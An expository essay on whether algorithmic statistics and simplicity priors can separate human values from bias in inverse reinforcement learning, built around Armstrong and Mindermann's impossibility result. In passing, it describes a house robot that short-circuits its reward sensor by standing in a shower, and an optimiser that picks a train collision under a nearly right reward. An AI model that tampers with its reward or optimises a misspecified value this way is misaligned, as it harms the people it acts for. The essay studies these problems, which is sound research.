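# Can algorithmic statistics separate human values from noise and bias in behaviour?

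## Reading values off behaviour, and measuring simplicity

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person values from what the person does. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function (a numerical score over situations and actions) from observed, optimal behaviour. But human behaviour is rarely optimal, because people make both random and systematic errors. Anyone who infers values from choices therefore has to decide which parts of the behaviour express what the person wants and which are mistakes.

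The theory of Kolmogorov complexity looks like a natural tool for that decision. It measures an object's simplicity by the length of its shortest description, which makes the scientist's preference for simple explanations precise. Algorithmic statistics, a branch of the theory, separates the regular part of data from the random part. If the same mathematics could separate values from errors, we could learn what people want from their behaviour alone.

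### States, actions, planners and rewards

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a toy town where a walker crosses a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut store. Each position on the grid is a state, and the steps open to the walker are the actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. If movement isn't random, a step east always leads one square east. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and it is high for sitting down at a place the walker likes. Together, these four parts form a Markov decision process.

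Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the policy, the rule for what the person does in each state. The usual reason for doing this, instead of having a machine copy the policy, is that a reward function carries over to situations that the record of behaviour never covered. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application. A team fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

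In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) connect the reward to the policy with a planner, a map p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the person's foresight, forgetfulness, impatience and confusion. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a person when p(R) is the policy the person follows. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer knows this policy perfectly, so any remaining doubt about R cannot come from a lack of data.

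### Noisy rationality

Most work in the field fixes the planner in advance. The standard assumption is that people are noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational: they take an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s. Then

P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, b)), with the sum over all available actions b.

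At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows the person gets closer to always picking the best action. To infer values from behaviour, an observer inverts the formula, taking actions chosen more often to be more valuable and treating the rarer choices as mistakes. The odds of choosing a over b are exp(α(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))), so an observer who sees a chosen twice as often as b concludes that a is worth more than b by ln 2 / α, or about 0.69 / α.

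Economists derived the same formula in a different way. They assume that each option has a private shock added to its value, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and that the person always takes the option with the highest total. To an observer who cannot see the shocks, the person's choices then follow exactly the exponential rule. As Rawat and Rust explain, the shocks in this model are part of what the person wants at that moment, and the person makes no mistakes. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which puts a prior probability on every reward function and updates it on the choices, treats the same randomness as error. So even here the same data fit two accounts, one that places the randomness in the reward and one that places it in the planner, and their predictions can coincide.

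Fixing the planner does not determine the reward either. Rawat and Rust give a trivial solution that fits any behaviour, in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. With α = 1, the value of a state in this version of the theory is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its action values. If all future states have value zero, those exponentials are the choice probabilities, which sum to one. The current state's value is then log 1 = 0, so the zero values are consistent and the formula returns the observed policy exactly. There are known ways to resolve this ambiguity. For instance, observing one person in two environments with sufficiently different transitions determines the reward up to a constant, but only if the observer has the right planner.

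With people, the observer generally does not. The toy town paper gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A noisily rational model may predict this person's next cigarette very well, but it will assign them a preference for smoking. As the record grows, independent errors average out, but errors that point the same way each time accumulate, and the model treats them as preference.

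In the town example, the walker sets out for the cafe by the shortest path, passes a donut store and goes in. One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + d) of its face value. With d in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23), so the preference flips as the moment approaches. A walker who does not foresee the flip sets off for the cafe and ends up with a donut. When such a walker picked the donut store in two episodes out of three, a noisily rational model inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Evans and colleagues allowed for hyperbolic discounters as well, and their program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the cafe. That is a modest figure from three observations, and the program could reach it only because its designers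 had included this particular bias among the possible explanations.

An observer who assumes the wrong planner can infer a badly wrong reward. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), the loss from assuming Boltzmann rationality was much larger than the differences that the various irrationalities made when the observer modelled them correctly. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate find that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong and Bhatia also construct small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors, but they identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the human model. A better model of human error is therefore useful,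 but someone still has to supply it.

The Boltzmann rule is also a strange model of limited minds. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann person would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly, then choose among them with a precise amount of randomness. The rule survives because it is convenient, and it remains the usual model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of two answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that using a single fixed noise parameter there amounts to treating every departure from the person's values as uniform random noise. They instead use a separate language model to judge which comparisons look biased, and lower the parameter for those.

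### The anchored buyer

Suppose a buyer values a cordless keyboard at $25. Asked for a price, the buyer names $25 plus a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $5. This scatter is noise, variation that no short rule predicts. Now suppose someone first asks the buyer for the last two digits, s, of their social security number. The buyer's mean valuation becomes $18.75 + s/4 (three quarters of $25 plus one quarter of s), with the same scatter around it. Digits of 08 lower the mean to $20.75, and digits of 80 raise it to $38.75. This shift is bias, a systematic departure from what would best serve the buyer's values. Unlike the noise, it is predictable to anyone who knows s.

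Psychologists call this effect anchoring. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) demonstrated it with 55 MBA students. The students said whether they would buy each of six products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the bottom fifth offered $16.09 on average and those in the top fifth offered $55.64 (a correlation of .516). Across the products, students with above-median numbers named values 57 to 107 percent higher than the rest.

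The $25 in the example is assumed. Ariely and colleagues concluded that their students either had no personal value for such products or could not retrieve one.

Suppose an observer who allows for noise but not for anchoring sees a long record of sales, each with a new s that is equally likely to be any value from 00 to 99. The average of s is 49.5, so the average price settles at about $31.13. The spread of s adds to the buyer's own scatter, giving the prices a standard deviation of about $8.78. The observer will conclude that the buyer values the keyboard at $31.13 and is rather erratic. Both estimates are wrong, and ten thousand more sales will only make the observer more confident in them.

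An observer who notices the dependence on s can make much better predictions, and will soon recover the rule $18.75 + s/4. This rule could describe a buyer who values the keyboard at $25 and has an anchoring planner, or a buyer with an accurate planner who really values the keyboard more when s is high. Calling the shift a bias assumes the first account. Most people would readily choose that account, and a natural explanation is that it is simpler.

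### Kolmogorov complexity

Testing that idea requires a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a binary string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) begins with a string of 10,000 ones. A one-line loop prints it, and the only part of the program that grows with the string is the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. The digits of π look patternless, but their complexity is also low because a short program generates them. A string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because there are too few short programs to print most strings. Among all strings of length n, fewer than one in 2^k has a complexity below n − k, so fewer than one in a thousand can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

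Partly regular behaviour falls in between. If a person takes the better of two options nine times out of ten, with independent slips, the shortest description of a long record needs about 0.47 bits per choice, because it must include when the slips occurred and their timing follows no rule. The definition also extends from strings to functions. The complexity of a planner or a reward function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The buyer's rule $18.75 + s/4 needs only a very short program, while a list of the random amounts added at each sale needs a longer one.

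The definition depends on the programming language, but only within limits. By the invariance theorem, the complexities of x in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant C, which depends on the languages but not on x. To see why, suppose we write a compiler for the second language in the first. The compiler followed by the shortest program for x in the second language is a program for x in the first, so the complexity of x in the first language exceeds its complexity in the second by at most the compiler's length. The same argument works in the other direction.

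The constant soon becomes negligible as strings grow longer, which is why Grünwald and Vitányi describe the theory as inherently asymptotic. But when two objects are short, the constant can determine which one counts as simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which a favoured planner-reward pair has the single digit 0 as its code and all its rivals have extremely long codes. They therefore confine their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term with no generally accepted definition.

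A second limit is that no program can compute K. If one could, then another program, given a number m, could run through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least m. This second program needs a fixed number of bits, c, plus roughly 2 log m bits to write down m, so the string it prints has a complexity of at most c + 2 log m. For large m that is less than m, which is a contradiction. A program can still approach K from above. Any compression program, such as gzip, gives an upper bound, though in general nobody can tell how far the bound lies above the true value.

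### The simplicity prior and free lunches

Complexity can guide inference by setting the odds of hypotheses before any evidence arrives. The simplicity prior gives each hypothesis h a weight of 2^−K(h), so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. The weights sum to at most one because the standard definition of K ensures that no valid program is the beginning of another. Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the probability that h gives to the data. If two hypotheses fit the data equally well, their odds stay the same however much data there is, so a hypothesis that is ten bits simpler stays favoured by 1,024 to 1. Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of prediction on a closely related prior, which adds up the weights of all the programs that print a given string.

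The prior became known as an answer to the "no free lunch" theorems. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove a simple version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If every way of assigning two labels to a finite set of objects is equally probable, then any algorithm that sees some of the labels and predicts the rest will be wrong half the time on average. This is because each labelling that fits the examples has a counterpart that also fits them but gives the remaining objects the opposite labels. Even if the sky has been blue for a thousand years, a uniform prior makes a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one.

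The simplicity prior breaks the tie because "blue every day" is a shorter program than "blue until a certain day, then green", which must also specify the day. Picking one of the roughly 365,000 days in a thousand years takes about 18 bits, unless the date has a short description of its own, so each such hypothesis starts some hundreds of thousands of times less probable than plain blue. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the preference for simplicity by arguing that the world is massively structured and that every scientist relies on this bias, knowingly or not. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) states more cautiously that a preference for low complexity suffices for learning when the data themselves have low complexity.

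Even in supervised learning, a simplicity prior has limits. Lattimore and Hutter call their basic free-lunch result extremely weak, and they show how a poor choice of examples defeats the prior. Suppose the label of each four-digit binary string is its first digit, and the learner sees only the labels of the eight strings that begin with 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong about all eight remaining strings. The prior extends patterns that appear in the examples, so it cannot supply a distinction that they never show.

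Behaviour may be a record of this sort, since it shows the policy but never the planner or the reward separately. Armstrong and Mindermann's central result is that a simplicity prior, which normally solves no-free-lunch problems, does not solve this one. But they compare whole explanations by total length, and algorithmic statistics offers finer tools. It uses two-part codes, which first state a model and then pick out the data given the model, much as an astronomer's records divide into the law of gravity and the errors of measurement.

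The anchored buyer's record contains a value of $25, a pull towards s, and a scatter of $5. Only the scatter lacks a short rule, so dividing the record into structure and noise would seem to leave the value and the pull together as structure. Some refinement of the theory might be able to separate them, or separating them might require information beyond the record of what the buyer did.

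## Why a simplicity prior does not pick out a person's values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue against relying on simplicity in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, another version of their paper on Occam's razor. They start by assuming that an observer knows the environment and the person's policy π, and so has nothing left to learn by watching. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The policy assigns one action to every state, including states the person never reaches and states in which somebody is manipulating them.

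Paul Christiano posed much the same puzzle in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The task is to extract any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considered this problem wide open. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate them, although machine learning usually treats a more accurate model as a better one. Doing better than the person requires identifying which of their actions were mistakes.

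### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong first set out the argument in a forum post, *Humans have no values*, using an agent with two buttons. The agent keeps pressing one button and switches to the other whenever an outsider presses a third button, X. Even though we know the agent's whole program, we can interpret pressing X as coercive brain surgery, as release from an annoying social obligation, or as a change in which button gives the agent pleasure. Each interpretation implies a different reward function, but all of them predict the same presses.

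Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their first theorem that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. Knowing the policy therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that never return π.

With two states and two actions, there are four possible policies. Suppose the observer is considering N reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4^N planners, and for any given reward function exactly a quarter of them return the observed policy. If the observer starts out thinking all planners equally likely, whatever the reward function, then the observed policy has probability 1/4 under every reward function. Seeing the policy therefore doesn't change the observer's beliefs about what the person values.

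In the toy town experiment, a program did infer that a walker who ended up with a donut probably preferred the vegetarian cafe, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it considered only six planners. The walker could be noisily rational, a hyperbolic discounter who foresees their own reversals, or one who doesn't, and in each case might or might not know which restaurants were open. None of the six planners was anti-rational. Even with so short a list, some results took the form "either the noise is very high or the walker is naive", which constrains the planner and reward jointly but not separately.

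### How badly a machine could do

The theorem does not show how much the ambiguity matters when a machine later acts for the person. Suppose the machine acts in a second environment with the same states and actions but possibly different transitions. If the person's reward function is R, let V_R(σ) be the expected total reward of a policy σ, and let V*_R be the highest expected total reward that any policy could achieve. The regret of σ is V*_R − V_R(σ).

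Now compare R with its negative, −R. Any policy that earns a total of x under R earns −x under −R, so when we add the two regrets, the terms containing σ cancel:

[V*_R − V_R(σ)] + [V*_−R − V_−R(σ)] = V*_R + V*_−R.

The right-hand side does not depend on the machine's policy, so any policy must have a regret of at least half this sum under one of the two rewards. The sum is also the regret of the worst possible policy under R, since the worst policy for R is the best one for −R. If we choose the R for which the sum is largest, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret any policy could have. Watching the person cannot lower this bound, because by the first theorem both R and −R are compatible with whatever they do.

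For example, suppose a machine must serve either tea or coffee, and R gives 1 for tea and −1 for coffee. If it always serves tea, its regret is 0 under R and 2 under −R. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 under either, which is half the maximum, so the machine cannot guarantee a lower expected regret than this however long it watches the person.

The bound has an earlier source, a theorem with the same factor of one half in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The paper studies machines that see their reward through a faulty sensor. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor and produces the maximum reading. Rewards run from 0 to 1. If we replace every true reward r with 1 − r, and change the fault to cancel the replacement, the robot sees the same readings as before. It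 therefore cannot tell whether the shower is bad and the sensor faulty there, or the shower is good and the sensor faulty everywhere else.

A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that this part of the paper was therefore not new. The planner stands between the reward and the behaviour, just as the faulty sensor in the earlier setting stands between the reward and the reading. Armstrong and Mindermann replied that the earlier setting was unrelated to inferring rewards. The reviewer was not persuaded, and advised them to put less weight on the regret bound and more on the simplicity result. This advice seems right, since the proofs in both settings depend on reversing the reward.

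The bound also concerns only the worst case, and it treats R and −R alike. An observer with good reason to think −R very unlikely could act on R and expect little regret. A simplicity prior might make −R very unlikely, just as it makes a green sky tomorrow unlikely.

### Three degenerate pairs

The earlier example of the buyer who values a keyboard at $25 but anchors on two digits shows what the prior would have to rule out. Suppose a shop offers the keyboard for $30 and there is no random scatter. The buyer's valuation is $20.75 with the digits 08, so they decline, and $38.75 with the digits 80, so they buy. This gives a policy with two states and two actions.

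In the intended pair, every purchase loses the buyer $5, whatever the digits. Rewards are measured in tens of dollars to keep them between −1 and 1, so the reward for buying is −0.5 and the reward for declining is 0. The anchored planner turns this reward into the observed policy, and buying at 80 is a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs that produce the same policy. The first combines an indifferent planner, which returns π for every reward, with a reward of zero everywhere. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The third negates both the planner and the reward of the second. A negated planner acts on the negated reward, (−p)(R) = p(−R), so the negated greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The table also includes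 the intended pair with both its planner and its reward negated.

| Pair | Planner | Buy at 08 | Decline at 08 | Buy at 80 | Decline at 80 | A machine maximising this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Anchored | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Never buys |
| Indifferent | Declines at 08 and buys at 80, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | May do anything |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Buys only at 80 |
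| Negated greedy | Takes the action with the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Buys only at 08 |
| Negated intended | Anchored, but acts on the reversed reward | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Always buys |

All five pairs predict that the buyer declines at 08 and buys at 80, but they differ on which choices are mistakes. The buyer makes no mistakes in the greedy pair, but makes one at every step in the negated greedy pair, losing one unit each time. In the indifferent pair the buyer makes no mistakes because every outcome is equally good to them.

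In physics, such a disagreement would be harmless. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute it in favour of general relativity, but an engineer would get the same answers from either theory. The pairs in the table also make identical predictions about the buyer. But a machine that shops on the buyer's behalf uses the reward function without the buyer's planner, and the last column shows how far the results diverge.

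Even a reward function that is nearly right can be dangerous when a machine optimises it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites the impossibility result as one reason why human values are hard to specify. It gives the example of a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. The agent's values match the human ones on three settings, but it gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide, so a sufficiently powerful optimiser will choose the collision. The paper proves that in a finite world where people consider no state perfect, an error about a single state can be enough to cause the worst outcome.

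### Why the degenerate pairs are among the simplest

A preference for short descriptions does not rule out the greedy pair, even though the pair looks contrived, because a short program can turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Armstrong writes in *Humans have no values* that he had at first thought Kolmogorov complexity might help.

The conversion uses six basic operations:

- run a planner on a reward function to obtain a policy;
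- turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always returns it;
- turn a policy into the reward function that pays 1 for following it;
- attach the zero reward to a planner;
- attach the greedy planner to a reward function;
- reverse the signs of both members of a pair.

We first run the intended pair's anchored planner on the intended reward, which gives the policy "decline at 08, buy at 80". To get the indifferent pair, we combine the zero reward with a planner that ignores its input and always returns this policy. To get the greedy pair, we turn the same policy into a reward function and combine it with the greedy planner. Reversing the signs then gives the negated greedy pair.

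Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions, nor the sign reversal alone, adds more than c bits to the length of a pair's shortest description. Every general-purpose language satisfies this for some c, because a fixed conversion routine adds at most a constant number of bits, as the compiler does in the invariance theorem. Only the size of c is in question. In most ordinary languages the greedy planner, for instance, takes little more than a loop over the actions that stores the best one so far.

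Their Proposition 7 follows quickly. Let (p, R) be the simplest pair compatible with the person's policy, and let m be its complexity. Converting it to the indifferent pair adds at most c bits, so the indifferent pair has complexity at most m + c. The indifferent pair is also compatible, so its complexity is at least m. The same reasoning applies to the other two degenerate pairs, so all three lie within c bits of the minimum. No program can compute K, but the proof doesn't need to identify the simplest pair or calculate its complexity.

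Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so the pair's description must be at least as long as the policy's, K(π), up to a constant. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum because they consist of the policy and a short wrapper. Anything else a pair specifies, such as which actions were mistakes and how serious they were, can lengthen its description but not shorten it.

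Proposition 7 shows that the intended pair can be at most c bits shorter than the degenerate ones, but not that it is any longer. If c were 100, a simplicity prior could still favour the intended pair by 2^100 to 1. That is true even though a human policy may take billions of bits to describe, because the odds depend on the difference in length and not on the ratio. The reviewer who questioned the regret bound also complained that the constant could be large, and asked for an upper limit on it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, and the conclusion that the prior favours the degenerate pairs depends on this conjecture.

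Changing what we measure does not obviously help either. Penalising only the complexity of the reward function favours the indifferent pair, which has the simplest possible reward. Penalising only the planner's complexity does not rule out the greedy pair, because its planner is also very simple. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should be of comparable complexity, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one can mix the pairs to divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion. For the keyboard, we could use the indifferent planner and zero reward at 08, and the greedy planner with a reward for buying at 80. This mixture is no more plausible an account of the buyer than the original pairs.

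Machine learning systems use regularisation, a family of methods that penalise complicated models during training, instead of Kolmogorov complexity. In a note introducing a repost of the original argument, Rohin Shah writes that the proof does not clearly apply to every regularisation technique, but he thinks it suggests that they would fail too.

### Reversing the signs

The last row of the table does not depend on any conjecture about how complex human values are. If a planner p and a reward R produce the policy π, then so do −p and −R, because the two minus signs cancel: (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

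Proposition 8 shows that (p, R) and (−p, −R) have nearly the same complexity, differing by at most c bits. Reversing the signs adds at most c bits, so K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c. Reversing them again restores the original pair, so K(p, R) ≤ K(−p, −R) + c. This holds for every compatible pair, including the intended one, however long its description is.

In the keyboard example, the reversed pair describes a buyer who values the keyboard at $35, so buying it for $30 brings a gain of $5. Buying when the digits are 80 becomes the correct decision, and declining when they are 08 becomes the mistake. The reversed planner is strange because it treats a gain of $5 as a loss of $5 before anchoring on the digits, but describing it takes hardly any more bits than describing the original planner.

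The original pair's advantage from having two fewer minus signs depends on notation. At eight bits per character, the signs add 16 bits, which would favour the original pair by 65,536 to 1. But argmax and argmin, the standard commands for finding a maximum and a minimum, have six letters each, so a planner that maximises can be exactly as long as one that minimises. An engineer who writes everything in terms of costs would call the $5 loss a cost of 5 and the $5 gain a cost of −5, and the additional sign would then fall on the other pair. A difference this small reflects the conventions of the language and is not evidence about the buyer.

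A simplicity prior gives no principled reason to prefer either R or −R, the two reward functions whose regrets add up to a fixed sum. An observer therefore can't rely on simplicity to make −R improbable enough to act confidently on R, a possibility the regret bound had left open.

When Armstrong reposted the argument in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a commenter objected that people plainly don't want the opposite of what they pursue. The commenter had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich, though they could have stabbed themselves, and argued that any reward function that ranks the stabbing higher must surely be wrong. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but that a great many others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one.

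The commenter's conclusion is surely correct, but the sandwich alone does not establish it. The reversed pair also predicts the sandwich, by combining a desire to be stabbed with a planner that reliably avoids what the person desires. The test works only because we assume that people's planners are not like that, which is a weak normative assumption. If we assume that people generally serve their own values better than they would by acting at random, we can usually tell R from −R. The greedy pair fully satisfies this assumption, however, because in it the person always does what they value most.

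### What depends on the language

The first theorem, the regret bound and the compatibility of the degenerate pairs involve no programming language, so they hold without qualification. Propositions 7 and 8 hold in every general-purpose language, but the value of c differs between languages. They are informative only when c is small, and Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if its c is one "that we feel is intuitively low enough".

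That definition isn't circular, because the six operations, which include applying a function, ignoring an input and changing a sign, make no reference to people, values or mistakes. In the rigged language whose code for the intended pair is just 0, adding two minus signs to that pair would make its description enormously longer, which is odd whatever one thinks about human values. The designer of such a language would also have to know the intended pair already, so the information about what the person values would come from the designer, not from simplicity.

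### Milder ambiguities

Researchers knew long before 2018 that behaviour does not fix a unique reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two forms of the problem. The first, representational unidentifiability, arises because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states are equivalent to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). This ambiguity does no harm, because a machine that optimises either version will behave identically. Constant rewards are a special case that Amin and Singh set aside, because they make every policy optimal and so no experiment can exclude them.

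Experimental unidentifiability, their other category, comes from observing a person in too few environments. Someone who always takes the only road out of a village has not revealed which roads they like. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a single environment can leave such ambiguity even with unlimited ideal feedback, and that a reward learned there may then fail in another environment. The remedy is to observe the person in more varied environments. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose the transitions freely needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to recover the reward function, apart from its units.

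Assuming noisy rationality also leaves the reward ambiguous. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the person is noisily rational and the transitions are fixed, the policy determines the reward except for *potential shaping* and changes in situations the person never reaches. To shape a reward, we give each state a number, called its potential, then add the current state's potential to each reward and subtract the expected potential of the next state. If a person passes through states with potentials 3 and 5 and then stops, the additions are 3 − 5 and 5 − 0, which total 3, the starting potential. Shaping therefore adds the same expected amount to every policy and makes none more attractive relative to the others. The expected next potential depends on the transitions, so observing the person in a second environment with different transitions can help.

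All these results assume a planner. Amin and Singh assume that the person behaves optimally, and Rawat and Rust describe both inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics as assuming that people maximise expected reward. How much an observer can recover depends heavily on which planner is assumed. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, an observer who assumes only that the person is a "no-regret" learner, one whose average shortfall shrinks towards zero over time, can in general infer only the preferred action in each state. The paper bounds the error in the entire reward function when the observer instead assumes that the learner is Boltzmann-rational.

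Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind of unidentifiability, which arises when the planner is unknown too. Unlike a change of units, it affects what a machine should do, and observing the person in more environments does not necessarily remove it. We can treat the current task as part of the state, so that the person's behaviour across a thousand tasks forms one large policy, and the first theorem then applies to that policy. An observer could assume that the person uses the same planner in every task, which would exclude many arbitrary combinations. But it would not exclude the reversed pair, because if p and R together predict what the person does in each of the thousand tasks, then −p and −R predict the same actions.

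## Whether the intended explanation is longer than its rivals

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are within a few bits of the shortest explanation of a person's behaviour, but it does not establish how long the intended pair is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable pair is well above the minimum length (Conjecture 9). They believe this because human bias is full of detail, human judgements of rationality are contingent, and nobody has found a formula that extracts values from behaviour.

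### Grounds for the conjecture

Besides the policy, a planner-reward pair determines how far each action falls short of the best one available. One version of the paper measures this with a function B, the bias function. In state s,

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max R(s, a), with the maximum over all available actions a.

In the keyboard example, the intended pair gives B = 0 at the digits 08 and B = −0.5 at 80, while each degenerate pair gives a single value everywhere, either 0 or −1. For a real person, the intended pair would yield mistakes of many sizes across a huge number of situations, and its description must contain enough information to compute them all. B depends only on immediate rewards, so it also counts a sensible sacrifice for a later gain as a mistake. The paper's later version avoids this by measuring bias by regret.

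Armstrong and Mindermann first turned the idea into a theorem. Let C be a constant large enough to cover the conversions between pairs. The degenerate pairs then have length at most K(π) + 4C. They assume that describing π and B together takes more than K(π) + 5C bits. A program for the intended pair can produce both π and B with at most C extra bits, so the intended pair must be longer than K(π) + 4C. It is therefore longer than the degenerate pairs.

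The reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper who had questioned the regret bound also called this assumption strong and unjustified, and thought the 5 looked contrived to make the proof work. After reading the reply, the reviewer found the explanation convincing and offered to raise the paper's score. But the assumption is very close to the conclusion, because it amounts to saying that B remains complex even to someone who knows the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conceded that a simple route from the policy to B would undermine the theorem.

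A different kind of reason is that human judgements are contingent. Armstrong's example is that paying more because of an anchor is a bias, while paying more for better-tasting chocolate is not. In both cases the buyer pays more when something changes, and we cannot learn from the purchases alone which change should matter. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a machine that decides a coffee drinker does not really want coffee. By similar reasoning, the machine could decide that someone who has never taken heroin is making a mistake, since after trying it they would behave as though they wanted it.

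People largely agree on such cases, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. If those assumptions could easily have been different, we have no reason to expect the shortest program to reproduce them. Armstrong adds that dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes feels simple to us because we cannot switch off our theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and wishes to others, though this ability is very hard to write as code.

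A person's behaviour depends on their patience, their rewards and their beliefs about what will happen next. Rawat and Rust describe proofs by economists and computer scientists since 1993 that behaviour does not determine all three without further restrictions. Researchers can infer some of these by fixing others. For a tennis server, they can set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, restrict the form of the beliefs, and then infer what the server believes.

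This record is weak evidence for the conjecture. The proofs show that many explanations fit the same behaviour, but one of them could still have a short description given that behaviour. A formula of 1,000 bits would be tiny compared with a human policy, and nobody has searched more than a negligible fraction of the 2^1000 candidates of that length.

### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that the degenerate pairs are close to minimal but rejected the arguments for Conjecture 9. Kokotajlo's alternative, the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy.

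The greedy pair rewards the person for following π, so its description has to contain a program for π. If people produce their behaviour by applying something like p to something like R, the shortest program for π may be the one that runs p on R. The greedy pair would then contain the intended pair plus extra code, and a search through explanations in order of length would find the intended pair first. Kokotajlo does not believe this is the case, but argues that the paper had not ruled it out.

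Even a very long explanation can be the shortest one available, so this reply rebuts the common argument that the conjecture is true because human values and biases are complicated.

Kokotajlo also describes a case in which simplicity seems to guide our judgement of what someone wants. A person professes concern for the poor but gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective causes. We could say that they want to help the poor and list the weaknesses that get in the way, or that they want others, and themselves, to believe that they care. The second explanation is much shorter, and many people would accept it for that reason.

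But both explanations assume a recognisably human planner. The example leaves out the possibility that the person simply values giving exactly the amounts they gave. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that simplicity helps once we have made some normative assumptions. For instance, it is simpler to suppose that most incidents of shame imply similar things than to interpret each one separately. So the charity example supports using simplicity to choose among reasonable pairs, which is less than the hypothesis requires.

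### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo also objects that the argument would prove too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, with laws L that act on initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. Here too we can construct degenerate pairs. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a law that E then happens, or they could already contain all of E, with laws that do nothing. Both pairs are about as short as the shortest description of E. If such pairs showed that we cannot use simplicity to find a person's values, they would also show that we cannot use it to find the laws of physics.

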